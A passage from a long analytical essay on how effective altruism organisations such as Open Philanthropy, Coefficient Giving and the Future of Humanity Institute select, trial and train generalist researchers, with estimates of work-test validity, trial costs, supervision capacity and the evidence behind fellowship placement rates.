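| Case 1: networks | 900 | 52 | 5.8% |
| Case 1: everyone else | 100 | 6 | 6.0% |
| Case 2: networks | 500 | 52 | 10.4% |
| Case 2: everyone else | 500 | 6 | 1.2% |

Outsiders did as well as insiders in the first case and nearly nine times worse in the second. The figure for cold outreach has the same problem. If only 20 strangers had applied after a cold message, and they were as good as everyone else, there would still be a 30% chance that none reached the top group.

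Even if the gap is real, the selection process might have caused it. People inside the network knew more about what Open Philanthropy wanted, and one of the tests may have favoured them.

Muehlhauser reports that about 40% of all applicants said they would need a visa to work in the United States, compared with 30% of the 58. Applicants who said they needed a visa therefore had a lower success rate, but chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in eight.

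The figure for encouragement is also imprecise, because he counted anyone with at least a 25% chance of not applying without it. About 15 people met that threshold, so encouragement may have brought in only four of them, or nearly all. Three of the five hires were in this group. A personal email takes so little time that it is worthwhile even at the low estimate.

### What a work test measures

Some of Open Philanthropy's tests came from GiveWell, which had refined them over several years and knew what a good answer looked like. Muehlhauser thought these tests were fairer and more reliable, but they were less relevant to the job. Open Philanthropy also wrote a new test that simulated evaluating a possible grant. It was closer to the real work and somewhat informative, but it may have given candidates too much credit for already knowing particular ideas. The committee had foreseen this problem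 but had no time to write a better test.

Suppose the test is to estimate the cost-effectiveness of a grant for cage-free campaigns. An applicant who has read GiveWell's blog for years will know roughly what format the graders expect. A health economist from a government ministry may reason just as well, but spend her first hour working out what the question means. If she scores lower, the graders can't tell whether she lacks judgement or only vocabulary. Giving every applicant a two-page briefing would reduce her disadvantage, as would asking a few capable outsiders to try the test first.

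In *Our Approach to Recruiting a Strong Team*, Hunt (2021) explains that Open Philanthropy later began paying people to try out its tests. Hunt, who was the organisation's recruiting manager, sometimes went through several versions of a test in a year before she was satisfied. Graders didn't know whose work they were reading, and generally passed only applicants who met a standard set in advance. Hunt also stopped asking for cover letters, because applicants' formatting made it hard to hide who had written them.

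Hunt also reports that impressive résumés did "a surprisingly bad job" of predicting work-test results. This is partly to be expected if only people with good résumés reached the tests. If a basketball coach picks only players over two metres tall, height will predict little about how well they play, although it matters a great deal in the general population. Psychologists call this *range restriction*, and it is central to a dispute over how well any selection method works.

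### How well selection methods predict performance

A selection method's *validity* is the correlation between applicants' scores and their later job performance, usually as rated by a supervisor. It is 0 if the scores are useless and 1 if they predict performance perfectly. For many years employers relied on a 1998 summary by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter, which gave work samples a validity of 0.54 and tests of general mental ability 0.51.

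Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argued in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* that many of these figures were too high. Researchers had adjusted them upwards for range restriction, using data from studies that tested applicants before hiring. But about 80% of the studies had tested existing employees, who had almost never been hired through the test in question. Their scores had usually lost little of their range, so a large adjustment wasn't justified. The follow-up article, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023), compares the old and new estimates. The last column below gives the validity that a method should exceed in about nine out of ten settings.

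| Method | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate | Exceeded in about 90% of settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Work sample test | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| General mental ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 |

In a *structured interview*, every candidate answers the same job-related questions and the interviewers score the answers on a fixed scale. An unstructured interview is a conversation, and in some settings it doesn't predict job performance at all. Structured interviews predict performance best on average, but their validity varies more between settings than the validity of work samples does. Work samples are therefore the safer choice for an employer that has never checked how well its own hiring methods predict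 performance.

Other psychologists objected that current employees are also a select group, particularly in mental ability, so leaving out the adjustment makes the estimates too low. Newer data on ability tests mostly support the lower figures. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* combines 153 samples from this century, with 40,740 people, and arrives at 0.22. In *A longitudinal meta-analysis of range restriction estimates*, Steel and Fariborzi (2024) found that some researchers had also inflated their estimates by comparing employees with the national population instead of with actual job applicants.

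These averages come from many occupations, but generalist researchers learn more of their work after they are hired than people in most of those occupations do. Sackett and colleagues point out that work samples and knowledge tests generally don't suit jobs learned that way. Open Philanthropy expected its analysts to learn much of the job after joining, so a test of grant evaluation could partly measure who had done it before. Supervisors' ratings are also a doubtful standard for research whose conclusions nobody can check for decades. The figure of 0.33 is therefore a reasonable starting assumption for a good work test, but nobody has measured it for this job.

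### What a trial adds

Validity can be turned into an estimate of how good the person hired will be. If an employer picks the top scorer from N applicants, then:

expected performance ≈ r × (expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution)

Here r is the validity, and performance is in standard deviations above the average applicant. Suppose 58 people apply, the size of Open Philanthropy's top group, but nobody has tested them yet. The highest of 58 test scores is expected to be about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, so with a work test of r = 0.33, the top scorer's expected performance is 0.33 × 2.3 = 0.76. On average, the hire would be better than roughly 78% of the applicants. But the test predicts performance so imprecisely that about one top scorer in five would turn out worse than the average applicant.

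Attracting more applicants helps little. With 580 applicants instead of 58, even if the extra ones are as good as the first 58, the expected maximum is only 3.1 and the hire's expected performance rises to about 1.0.

Adding a structured interview does slightly more. If its scores correlate at 0.3 with the test scores, which is an assumption, the two together have a validity of:

√[(0.33² + 0.42² − 2 × 0.33 × 0.42 × 0.3) ÷ (1 − 0.3²)] = 0.47

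That raises the result to 0.47 × 2.3 = 1.08.

Now suppose a three-month trial has a validity of 0.6. This is also an assumption, though it seems plausible that watching someone do the job for three months tells you more than a test does. An employer that tries out the 12 best on the work test and hires the best of them can expect:

- Average performance of the 12: 0.33 × 1.36 = 0.45
- Gain from picking the best in the trial: 0.56 × 1.63 = 0.91
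- Total: 1.36

The multiplier is 0.56 rather than 0.6 because the work test has already reduced the differences between candidates. The same method gives the other results in the table.

| Selection method, for one hire from 58 applicants | Expected performance | Months of paid trial |
|---|---|---|
| Work test | 0.76 | 0 |
| Work test and structured interview | 1.08 | 0 |
| Work test, then a trial for 12 | 1.36 | 36 |
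| Work test and structured interview, then a trial for 3 | 1.35 | 9 |
| Work test and structured interview, then a trial for 12 | 1.47 | 36 |

After a structured interview, trying out three candidates gives an employer most of the benefit of trying out twelve. This supports Open Philanthropy's decision to run smaller trials.

The cost of a trial depends on pay and severance. If each month costs $8,000 and everyone who isn't hired gets three months' severance, a trial for three people costs 15 months' pay, or $120,000, and one for twelve costs 69 months' pay, or $552,000. If an analyst who is one standard deviation better does work worth an extra $150,000 a year, the small trial's gain of 0.27 standard deviations is worth about $40,000 a year, which covers its cost in three years. Going from three trialists to twelve adds only 0.12 standard deviations, or $18,000 a year, so recovering the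 extra $432,000 would take 24 years.

A large trial may be more worthwhile when hiring people who direct large grants. Each grantmaker in Coefficient Giving's global catastrophic risks division is responsible for more than $10 million a year on average, according to its May 2026 job advertisement, *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*. If one standard deviation were worth $1 million a year there, the larger trial would pay for itself in under four years. Open Philanthropy also filled several posts from one trial, which lowered the cost per hire. The calculation leaves out staff time, which was Open Philanthropy's scarcest resource, and the value of any work the trialists produced.

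A shorter trial would be cheaper, but if Muehlhauser is right that this work needs a trial of at least four to six weeks, a one-week trial may be little more than a long work test. An employer with well-defined tasks and good examples to show could probably learn more in that week than Open Philanthropy did.

### Rounds in 2025 and 2026

Coefficient Giving still uses work tests, but its usual hiring process no longer includes a long trial. Open Philanthropy gave three tests in 2018. A later version of its careers page, *Expression of Interest*, mentions one to three, and Coefficient Giving now asks for one or two.

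| Employer and round | Stages |
|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, most posts, 2026 | application; screen, sometimes with a short interview; one or two paid work tests; interviews; references |
| GovAI, summer fellowship, 2025 | written submission; paid remote work test; interview |
| GiveWell, operations posts, 2026 | application without a cover letter; two-hour work trial; first interview; two or three more interviews or work trials; references |

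*Summer Fellowship 2025* describes the selection stages at GovAI, a research organisation that works on AI governance. GiveWell too tests how applicants reason through a complex task before interviewing them, though the operations posts it advertised aren't research jobs. Coefficient Giving's tests can be longer. *Our Approach to Recruiting a Strong Team* (2026), an interview with its recruiting lead, Phil Zealley, says that one might take five hours and that grading a full round might take a week.

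Employers' stated criteria depend on which kind of generalist they want. The closest current match to the analyst roles of 2018 is on Coefficient Giving's cause prioritisation team, which opened a hiring round in May 2026. Coefficient Giving wanted people who could do rough calculations with sparse data, write clearly and transparently, judge evidence well and move between topics, and it asked for at least three years of relevant experience. Research Fellows on the team typically have a master's degree or doctorate in a quantitative field and review evidence in depth. Strategy Fellows more often come from consulting or policy and work faster, with more assumptions.

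The criteria for the catastrophic risks round of the same month also included critical thinking, good judgement and calibrated writing, but gave equal weight to familiarity with the field, speed, and skill in building relationships. Two of the round's three "senior generalist" posts were for chiefs of staff and the third was a leadership and strategy role, so these count as generalist staff. However, some of the grantmaking posts included a good deal of research.

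Forethought wants researchers who can work without close direction. In its autumn 2025 advertisement, *(Senior) Research Fellow*, it asks senior fellows to do original research in poorly understood, interdisciplinary areas and to have their own views on what to study. Junior fellows mostly work with senior ones at first and spend 20–50% of their time on their own ideas. The advertised pay in Britain was £130,000–150,000 for senior fellows and £80,000–105,000 for junior ones. This pay gap fits reports that employers find independent researchers much harder to hire than promising beginners.

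A job advertisement shows whom an employer hopes to attract, but not which criteria decided who was hired. None of these employers has published a comparison of its hires' scores in the selection process with their later work. An organisation that has hired only twenty people could make that comparison from its own files, although the result would be very rough with so few.

Published figures on applicants are scarce too. ERA's *Hiring Retrospective*, on a 2023 research fellowship covering AI, climate, biosecurity and nuclear risk, reports 631 applications from 556 people. ERA gave résumés minimal weight and relied mainly on open-ended questions. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs conferences and other community programmes, published recruitment data and calculated that it had hired 2.4% of applicants for its core roles. A commenter on *Is it still hard to get a job in EA?* thought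 1.85%, or one hire for every 54 applications, was more accurate. The Centre's roles weren't mainly research posts, and many applications to any job are careless, so neither percentage is a good guide to a serious applicant's chances.

### Applications written with AI

Applicants can now have a language model draft their application and much of a take-home test. Recruiters in AI safety have met candidates whose résumés matched the job description perfectly but who couldn't discuss that experience on a call. Coefficient Giving now finds writing skill harder to assess. It is designing tests around abilities that it thinks models can't easily replicate, such as judgement in complex situations, and experimenting with video and other formats. It holds some late-stage tests partly or fully in person.

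Coefficient Giving may itself use AI to screen applications. In February 2026 it said that staff reviewed every application manually, so as not to miss anyone whose résumé lacked a keyword. In its May advertisement, it warned that it might use AI in the first screening, including to detect applications drafted with AI, although a person would always make the decision. The two statements are compatible, but an applicant can't tell how much a reviewer will trust the software, and an honest applicant could be rejected if it wrongly flags her writing.

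Testing applicants' judgement is sensible, but AI models may now be able to do tasks they failed last year. An employer can check by giving the test to the newest model and having its answer graded blind alongside the applicants' answers. If it passes, the test no longer distinguishes good applicants from people who submit a model's answer.

Banning AI altogether makes the test less like the job if analysts use AI every day. One of the senior generalists in the May round, for example, would look for ways to automate much of the team's work with AI. An employer could allow any tool for the written test and then hold a structured interview about the answer. The candidate might have to defend the two numbers that matter most and explain what would reverse her recommendation. Someone who used a model to find papers and then read them should do well, but someone who only copied the answer should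 struggle.

Nobody seems to have published validity figures for either approach. The 0.33 for work samples comes from studies done before applicants had these tools, so an unsupervised written test may now be a worse predictor.

### The applicants' side

If an employer gives 100 people a five-hour test to fill one post, the applicants spend 500 hours on it in total. Coefficient Giving pays for this time, but many applications also take hours of unpaid writing. One experienced professional who tried to move into AI safety went through eight hiring stages in eight months for a job managing a small team.

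Doing well on tests is often not enough to get an offer. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) describes scoring 600 out of 600 on a coding test for the MATS training programme, where the average applicant scores 540. A mentor then asked for a research proposal as a work test, but yeedrag received no offer, while others got in with 480 or 500. This is one person's account of applying to technical fellowships, so it can't show how typical the experience is. But a perfect score apparently counted for little with many mentors, which shows why applicants find the process hard to understand.

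Employers seem to have misjudged the competition too. EA applicant, a pseudonymous commenter on the EA Forum, guessed that about half of the organisations they had applied to were surprised by how strong the applicants were. The commenter thought career advice in the movement was too optimistic as a result. An employer could at least tell applicants how many people reached each stage of its last hiring round.

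Some of the effort spent on an unsuccessful application can still be useful. In 2018 Open Philanthropy offered to introduce its strongest unsuccessful applicants to other employers. Coefficient Giving asks people to wait about a year before reapplying for the same role, but sometimes lets them skip a stage because of an earlier test. If several employers accepted each other's test results, with the applicant's consent, one good test could count for all of them.

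Visas are an extra obstacle for applicants from abroad. In 2018 Open Philanthropy found it fairly difficult to get American work visas for promising people, though Muehlhauser reported substantial progress by 2019. Coefficient Giving now hires for remote work in many countries and will consider sponsoring a visa. Forethought expects to be able to sponsor British and American visas in most cases. A three-month in-person trial is hardest for people who need a visa, have young children or would have to resign from a job first.

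Employers can avoid most of this expense by hiring people they already know. *Is EA still 'talent-constrained'?*, a forum post from 2025, recommends exhausting one's professional network before paying for a full hiring round. If an employer has worked with six possible candidates, and this experience predicts performance as well as the imagined trial, the one they rate highest would have an expected performance of 0.6 × 1.27 = 0.76. This is the same as for the top scorer when 58 strangers take a work test.

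This may be reasonable for any one employer, but if they all do it, people outside the network never get the chance to show what they can do, and staff become alike. This similarity is a particular weakness in generalist research, where colleagues with the same background are likely to miss the same literature and share the same untested assumptions.

Open Philanthropy was unhappy with the diversity of its 2018 applicants, despite special efforts to reach people from underrepresented backgrounds. It graded the work tests blind, but this couldn't make the applicant pool more diverse. Coefficient Giving now has two full-time staff looking for candidates from a wider range of backgrounds, and in 2025 its recruiters attended conferences in Nigeria, Mexico, Brazil and India. It also pays $5,000 to anyone who refers a successful candidate. Outsiders can claim the reward too, but people inside the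 network are most likely to know about it, so it may work against the wider search.

The choice of method also affects who gets through. In American data that Sackett and colleagues compiled, white candidates outscored Black candidates by an average of 0.67 standard deviations on work samples and 0.23 in structured interviews. If scores are normally distributed and the pass mark is set so that 10% of white applicants pass, about 2.5% of Black applicants would pass the work sample and 6.5% the interview. These averages may not hold for tests of generalist research, but they give employers a good reason to put substantial weight on structured interviews, which also have higher average validity than work samples.

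## Training and supervising generalist researchers

Even employers who select carefully will hire some people who have never turned a vague request into a recommendation. Few degrees teach this skill, and supervisors are reportedly scarce, so many people probably won't get the chance to learn it at work either. The four main ways to learn it differ most in how much of an experienced researcher's time they take.

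| Route | What the trainee does | Length | Supervision | Published outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice alone | exercises and short public write-ups | any | none, except readers' comments | none |
| Junior post | parts of an organisation's real projects | a year or more | a research manager | almost none |
| Fellowship | usually one project | six weeks to three months | a mentor | job placements, counted by the programmes |
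| Exploratory programme | several projects of the trainee's choice | one to two years | an adviser, plus supervisors for some projects | next jobs and selected work |

### A practice plan

Muehlhauser ended his account of Open Philanthropy's 2018 recruitment with advice for future applicants. He recommended writing clear explanations of complicated topics and posting them online, and learning to evaluate published studies. He also suggested learning the basics of cost-benefit analysis, effective altruism, statistics and microeconomics, and practising Fermi estimates and calibration, the latter with both trivia and real events. These were his personal ideas, and he warned that following them might not be worth the time.

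He didn't suggest a timetable. The one below fits his advice into six hours a week and could run for twelve weeks.

| Day | Time | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1 hour | Study one topic in statistics or microeconomics, such as elasticity or Bayesian reasoning, and do the exercises |
| Tuesday | 30 minutes | Make a Fermi estimate, then look up the answer |
| Wednesday | 1.5 hours | Read one study and write half a page on whether to believe it |
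| Thursday | 30 minutes | Make five forecasts on public questions and score any that have resolved |
| Saturday | 2.5 hours | Write about one question; post a finished piece every second week |

On a Tuesday, the learner might ask how many laying hens a country of 10 million people needs. If each person eats 200 eggs a year and a hen lays 300, the answer is 10 million × 200 ÷ 300, or about 6.7 million hens. When she looks up the real figure, she should also check which inputs were wrong, because two bad guesses can cancel out. For the Saturday pieces, she can draw questions from cost-benefit analysis and effective altruism, such as whether a particular town should pay for free flu vaccines.

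After twelve weeks the learner will have six public pieces to show an employer. The plan's main weakness is that nobody has to read them, so she could make the same mistake in all six. Two learners can partly solve this by exchanging drafts and each tracing one claim in the other's draft back to its source. Nobody seems to have compared people who followed such a plan with people who didn't.

### Guides and finished examples

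Open Philanthropy found that it wasn't ready to give new researchers enough help. Candidates on its 2018 trial attended seminars and a forecasting workshop, but staff had too few written guides to what they expected, how they managed people and how they built impact estimates. Staff also had no finished evaluations to show, so candidates found it hard to picture a completed one.

Staff began writing guides and examples, but Muehlhauser thought they could take years to finish. Somebody has to do a good impact evaluation before it can be used as an example, and the people best able to do one are also the busiest. He concluded that Open Philanthropy had to define its work better and improve its training materials before it could take on most of its strongest applicants. He suspected that several of the people it turned away could excel there later.

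An organisation can collect examples with less work by keeping a record of each project as it happens. A finished report shows a trainee what to aim for, but it leaves out the abandoned sections and the arguments that a manager persuaded the author to drop. She would learn more about how to produce one from the first outline, the manager's comments and a short note on which work turned out to be unnecessary.

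### Supervising a first project

Suppose a grantmaker has to decide whether to renew a $500,000 grant to an AI governance fellowship that has trained 40 people. A manager has been asked "Does the fellowship work?" and gives the job to a new analyst.

In their first meeting, the manager asks the analyst what the grantmaker would do with each possible answer. The grantmaker would pay up to $50,000 for each person who enters the field because of the fellowship, so the analyst needs to find out whether there are at least ten such people, enough to make the grant worth renewing. The manager gives her two weeks and asks for her guess before she starts. A short first project is best, because an analyst who spends six months on hers has to wait that long for comments on finished work.

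On the third day she brings a one-page outline whose headings are the claims she expects to make. Four of the five sections describe what former fellows do now, and none covers what rejected applicants do. The manager notices the gap in ten minutes. If he had waited for a full draft, she would have spent most of the two weeks on the wrong evidence.

He then picks one claim that the recommendation depends on, that 90% of former fellows work in the field, and they trace it together. The figure comes from a recruitment advertisement that doesn't say how many people the fellowship counted or what it counted as working in the field. The analyst asks for the underlying list and checks the next claim herself. Real programmes have similar problems. Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, examined 17 programmes and found that LASR Labs, which trains technical researchers,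 gives its 90% placement figure only in recruitment posts.

After ten days, the analyst estimates that the fellowship added between 15 and 25 people. She wants to interview more of them, but her manager tells her to stop because no plausible result would bring her estimate below ten. If her range had been 5 to 15, another week might have been worthwhile. New researchers often keep going because they fear criticism, so a manager may have to tell them explicitly that stopping is right. On her next project, the analyst can write the scope herself and choose which claim to check.

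### How many trainees a manager can take

Supervision of this kind takes several hours a week. Every input in the following calculation is an assumption. A manager works 40 hours a week and can spend 16 of them on supervision. A new analyst needs a one-hour meeting, two hours of reading and comments, and one hour for questions that come up in between:

16 ÷ (1 + 2 + 1) = 4 trainees

| Situation | Assumed hours per trainee per week | Trainees at once |
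|---|---|---|
| New trainee, well-defined question | 4 | 4 |
| New trainee, ill-defined question | 6 | 2 |
| New trainee, well-defined question, good guides and examples | 3 | 5 |
| Trainee after a year | 1.5 | 10 |

Having more applicants doesn't help, and having better ones helps only if they need less supervision. Written guides can help a good deal. If a guide takes 80 hours to write and saves one hour a week for each of four trainees, it saves as much time as it took to write in 20 weeks.

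The assumption of 16 hours is probably generous for someone who also does research. Cotton-Barratt (2020), in *AMA*, a public question-and-answer session, recommended that researchers look for chances to mentor but thought it hard to make mentoring more than half of one's work. He described mentoring as a thousand small skills and argued that trainees will often do better with several mentors, because each is good at different parts of it. He also expected demand for mentors to stay fairly high for at least a decade.

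A participant in that session suggested making trainees research assistants to the people qualified to mentor them, as many professors do with graduate students. If each assistant saved her mentor two hours a week, supervising her would take him a net two hours instead of four, and he could take on eight assistants. However, assistants work on questions someone else has already scoped, so they get less practice at scoping, the hardest part of the job.

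### Fellowships

A fellowship lets an organisation train people without committing to employ them. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute ran a six-week remote fellowship in the summer of 2020. *Review of FHI's Summer Research Fellowship 2020* reports that about 300 people applied, staff interviewed about 50, and 27 took part, from undergraduates to postdoctoral researchers. Thirteen worked on AI governance and five on broad questions about humanity's long-term future. By default, each fellow had a mentor and a project, and was expected to produce a research article or something similar.

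The Centre for Effective Altruism had run an earlier version in 2019 with only 11 fellows. At four hours each per week, 27 fellows would need 108 hours of supervision, which would take nearly seven managers on the assumptions above. The organisers found mentors at their own organisation and five others, including OpenAI and Open Philanthropy. Borrowing mentors is an efficient way to run the programme for one summer, but it takes time from the mentors' own work.

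Six weeks is long enough for a fellow to answer one small question, but leaves little time to apply what they learned to a second. Rethink Priorities tied its 2021 programme more closely to its own work by putting fellows and interns on major internal projects. It added seven workshops and presentations after participants gave feedback. In an exit survey, participants asked for more help with outside contacts and career choices, which suggests that many saw the fellowship partly as a way to find a job. Several later received offers from organisations aligned with effective altruism.

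The institute's AI governance team left Oxford in 2021 and became GovAI, which now runs its own summer fellowship. Governance fellowships rarely publish placement figures. Talos, which prepares people for careers in European AI policy, reports in a donation appeal that 58 of its 83 alumni (70%) were placed. Talos counted these placements itself, across several cohorts. Policy careers include many jobs other than research, so the figure doesn't measure how many generalist researchers Talos has trained.

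Technical programmes publish more, but their trainees mostly do specialised research. Thomas-Walters gives 2026 cohort sizes of 12 to 16 for LASR Labs, 30 for ARENA (which teaches technical skills) and 60 for MATS. In a cohort of 15, each person who finds a job raises the placement rate by almost seven percentage points.

### The Research Scholars Programme

The Future of Humanity Institute also ran a much longer programme, the Research Scholars Programme, which gave early-career researchers two salaried years to explore. It started in 2018, with Owen Cotton-Barratt as director. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, explains that the institute's job applicants had often seemed too focused on narrow topics and uninterested in connecting their research with anyone else's. Cotton-Barratt also pointed out that very few of the institute's own researchers had reached their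 topics by a straight academic path, and he argued in an interview for Times Higher Education's *Oxford career oasis gives scholars time to escape tunnel vision* (2021) that there should be better ways to reach them.

The Future of Humanity Institute's Research Scholars Programme aimed to make scholars better at choosing what to work on, based on the long-term consequences. Future grantmakers and policy staff could also apply if they wanted to do some research. On the programme's page, the institute advised people against applying if they already had a clear long-term topic or preferred detailed management.

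Applicants listed concrete questions they were curious about and projects that might be valuable, then described two of the projects in about 350 words each. They had to explain why each project mattered, how they would do it and what worried them most about it. Longlisted applicants did a trial task, and the best had an interview. Two common reasons for rejecting otherwise qualified people were that they overconfidently ignored obstacles to their own proposals and that they described a project's value too narrowly.

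Nine people started FHI's Research Scholars Programme in its first year, from about 150 applications, and ten in its second, from about 250, according to the programme's project manager in the comments on *What FHI's Research Scholars Programme is like* (2020). A member of the selection committee recalled there that nobody on the committee had previously known just under half of the applicants they took. This intake was much more open than Open Philanthropy's, whose best applicants came mostly through its own networks, although the two organisations measured this differently.

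Scholars kept most of their time free for their own projects. Four times a year they could spend six weeks on a single project under a supervisor. In the second year they chose a larger project of three to six months that was supposed to produce something useful. Each scholar met a personal adviser every fortnight and had a quarterly review with an advisory board they chose themselves. Scholars could also mentor the institute's summer fellows, which gave some of them practice as supervisors.

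About 11 of the 19 scholars described their experience for the 2020 collection. Most valued the freedom, and one called joining the best career decision they could have made at the time. But several struggled with having so little structure or guidance. A former mathematics student had expected to cope because they had worked on a master's thesis almost unsupervised. In mathematics, however, a supervisor had supplied the theorem to prove, and the student could tell for certain whether a proof was valid. On the programme, this scholar had to choose methods from any discipline and had little idea whether a paper was good or whether the work was going too slowly.

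Freedom alone may not train a generalist researcher. Beginners need someone to tell them when an answer is good enough, especially when the subject provides no test. A philosopher in the programme missed having senior people who could give subject-specific advice. Another scholar thought the programme had helped more with personal growth and soft skills than with their career or impact. The project manager warned that the sample probably wasn't representative.

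Ten scholars left in the autumn of 2020, and eight agreed to make their plans public. According to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Next steps for departing research scholars*, three took or continued jobs at the institute, one of them as project manager of the programme. One became a research analyst at a think tank on emerging technology, and another, who had done a doctorate in the philosophy of physics, became a postdoctoral fellow in AI ethics. Two went on to further degrees, and one received $200,000 to run a new research institute. These are respectable outcomes, but some of the scholars already had doctorates or had led research teams, so they might have done as well without the programme.

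Scholars also produced a good deal of work. Some helped write a large study of COVID-19 restrictions in 41 countries and an influential paper on how AI systems might learn unintended goals. Others helped build a forecasting service that advised governments during the pandemic. The institute chose these examples because it was proud of them, and many had several authors from elsewhere.

Cotton-Barratt said staff would judge the programme by following scholars' careers, asking what they would have done otherwise, and comparing them with people who had narrowly failed to join. He thought one possible failure was that scholars might do fairly good work but less than they would have done elsewhere, perhaps because ordinary academic pressure is surprisingly motivating. He had no plans to publish the results, because with so few scholars it would be hard to protect their privacy.

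Even a published review would have come too early to show whether the programme had worked. Cotton-Barratt wanted it to produce benefits mainly over about 40 years, and secondarily over about 15. He had also started without an explicit account of how it would produce them, which made it easier to experiment but harder for others to judge the results.

In May 2020 Open Philanthropy recommended about £1.3 million to hire future scholars (*Future of Humanity Institute — Research Scholars Programme*). The programme planned to take eight people in its next round. If the money was for those eight alone, it came to about £81,000 per scholar per year.

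Sandberg writes that Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's fundraising and hiring from 2020, and that much of an earlier £13.3 million grant remained unspent. Money therefore wasn't the main obstacle. A third cohort was still due to start in April 2021, but over the following years the institute lost most of its junior researchers. The faculty announced in late 2023 that it wouldn't renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

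Sandberg, who worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, blames the faculty's bureaucracy for its closure, though he admits that the institute put too little effort into its relations with the faculty. The university called the closure a difficult decision in a statement to Daily Nous (*The End of the Future of Humanity Institute*, 2024). None of this is evidence against the training itself, but a programme that depends on its host to hire every trainee can end for reasons unrelated to how well it trains them.

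### The Generator Residency

The Generator Residency, the Berkeley programme for generalist staff, ran from June to August 2026. Kairos, an organisation that runs AI safety talent programmes, set it up with Constellation, a shared workplace for people in the field. Residents were to spend the first few weeks writing and refining project proposals while meeting people working in AI safety. They would then carry out the projects, alone or in groups, with their own budgets and with mentors from established organisations. Some could stay for another three months.

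A research fellow usually has to produce an answer that somebody else can check. A resident has to get something running, such as a workshop or a new organisation, and learns from whether people turn up and whether the budget lasts. Both need judgement about which projects are worth doing, but a resident can succeed without weighing conflicting studies, and an excellent researcher may be very bad at organising a conference.

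The organisers created the residency because they thought existing programmes steered people towards research even when it didn't suit them. By their count, about seven fellowships for other kinds of work would train around 300 people in 2026, compared with 2,000 to 2,500 in research fellowships. They hoped to place most job-seeking residents in full-time roles at impactful organisations within a year. Results should therefore be available by late summer 2027, if the organisers define "impactful" before they count the placements.

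### What placement figures leave out

A programme's placement rate, the share of participants who find jobs afterwards, depends on whom it admitted as well as on what it taught. If a fellowship picks applicants whom employers already want, most will find jobs even if they learn nothing.

Talos's figures can illustrate the problem. Suppose half of its 83 alumni would have reached similar jobs without the fellowship. Suppose also that employers would have filled three-quarters of the extra jobs with someone equally good:

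- Alumni placed: 58
- Placed because of the fellowship: 58 − 41.5 = 16.5
- Added to the field: 16.5 × 0.25 ≈ 4

Both assumptions are invented, and more favourable ones would give a much larger number. Nobody can tell from the 70% figure alone which assumptions are right. Thomas-Walters found no programme among her 17 that had published evidence on whether employers could have filled the jobs with equally good people. The closest she found was a report by 80,000 Hours on 15 placements in which the employer hadn't otherwise been considering the candidate.

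None of the 17 programmes had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other group, and only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims. Thomas-Walters estimates that AI safety talent programmes have received at least $70 million. She is an evaluation specialist who is new to AI safety and has no stake in the programmes. She used AI to gather the figures, then checked each one against the live web page.

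MATS is among the most open of these programmes, but its figures are still hard to interpret. In an alumni survey with a 46% response rate, 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" wouldn't have happened without MATS. Even if every respondent answered that question, that 78% would be only 36% of all alumni, and "possibly" is a weak claim. 30% of alumni also said they would have taken part without a stipend, and Thomas-Walters argues that people this motivated are the most likely to have entered the field anyway.

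Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that the programme mainly tries to get strong people into AI safety faster, which is valuable even if they would have arrived eventually. About a quarter of alumni reported that it had brought their publication forward by at least a month. He also said that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS's impact in detail several times but had not published the results. His point about speed is a good one, but a comparison group could test it too, by measuring how long each person takes to find a first job in the field.

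### A better test

Thomas-Walters proposes comparing applicants just above a programme's admission threshold with those just below it, a method called *regression discontinuity*. If the two groups are otherwise similar, any sudden difference in their careers at the threshold is probably due to the programme. Her main measure would be whether each applicant works full time on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision. Programmes already hold the application scores, and much of the career information is public, so they could study past cohorts without changing their selection process. They would still need consent or another legal basis for using the data.

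There is some evidence that chance strongly affects scores near the threshold. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher's ratings of 60 junior AI safety researchers on a ten-point scale. The changes in these ratings over time had a standard deviation of 1.37 points. If those changes are independent and roughly normally distributed, a person rated half a point below another has about a 40% chance of turning out better.

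The main difficulty is sample size. A simple comparison needs about 170 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in employment from 45% to 60%, and regression discontinuity needs more. A programme with 15 places would take decades to collect enough people, so several programmes would have to combine their data. Some applicants who narrowly missed a place will also have joined another fellowship, which would make the effect look smaller than it is. The result applies only to people near the threshold, so if a programme does most of its good through two or three exceptional participants, the comparison won't capture it.

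A commenter suggested going further and admitting some well-qualified applicants by lottery. Kidd objected that choosing even slightly weaker fellows could be a significant loss when very advanced AI may be only a few years away. Limiting the lottery to applicants whom the graders can't confidently rank would mostly avoid this problem.

For generalist research, the comparison should also measure skill. Applicants near the threshold could spend a day on an unfamiliar question before the admissions decision and a day on another a year later. Graders who don't know who was admitted would then score whether each person found the most important consideration, checked its source and stated a sensible level of confidence. The training would count as effective only if admitted applicants improved more than those narrowly rejected, because most people get better at this work in a year anyway.

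Employers could add the hours a manager spends on each finished report. Suppose former fellows need two hours of supervision a week in their first job and comparable near-misses need four. On the earlier assumptions, a manager could then supervise eight former fellows instead of four near-misses. This would be a large benefit, but placement rates wouldn't show it if everyone in both groups had found a job.

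## Dividing the work with specialists, forecasters and AI systems

Training a generalist researcher takes months or years of a manager's time. An organisation that needs an answer sooner can give parts of a project to a specialist, a group of forecasters or an AI system. It makes sense to choose separately for each part, because the three are good at different things and their costs differ greatly. The manager also needs a way to check each result to know how much weight to put on it.

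### What specialists add

Specialists know things about their field that published summaries often leave out. A generalist comparing cages with cage-free barns could read twenty papers and conclude that barns are better for hens. A poultry vet might first ask how the barn is built, because hens that fly between high perches often break their breastbones. She may also know which figures farmers reported themselves.

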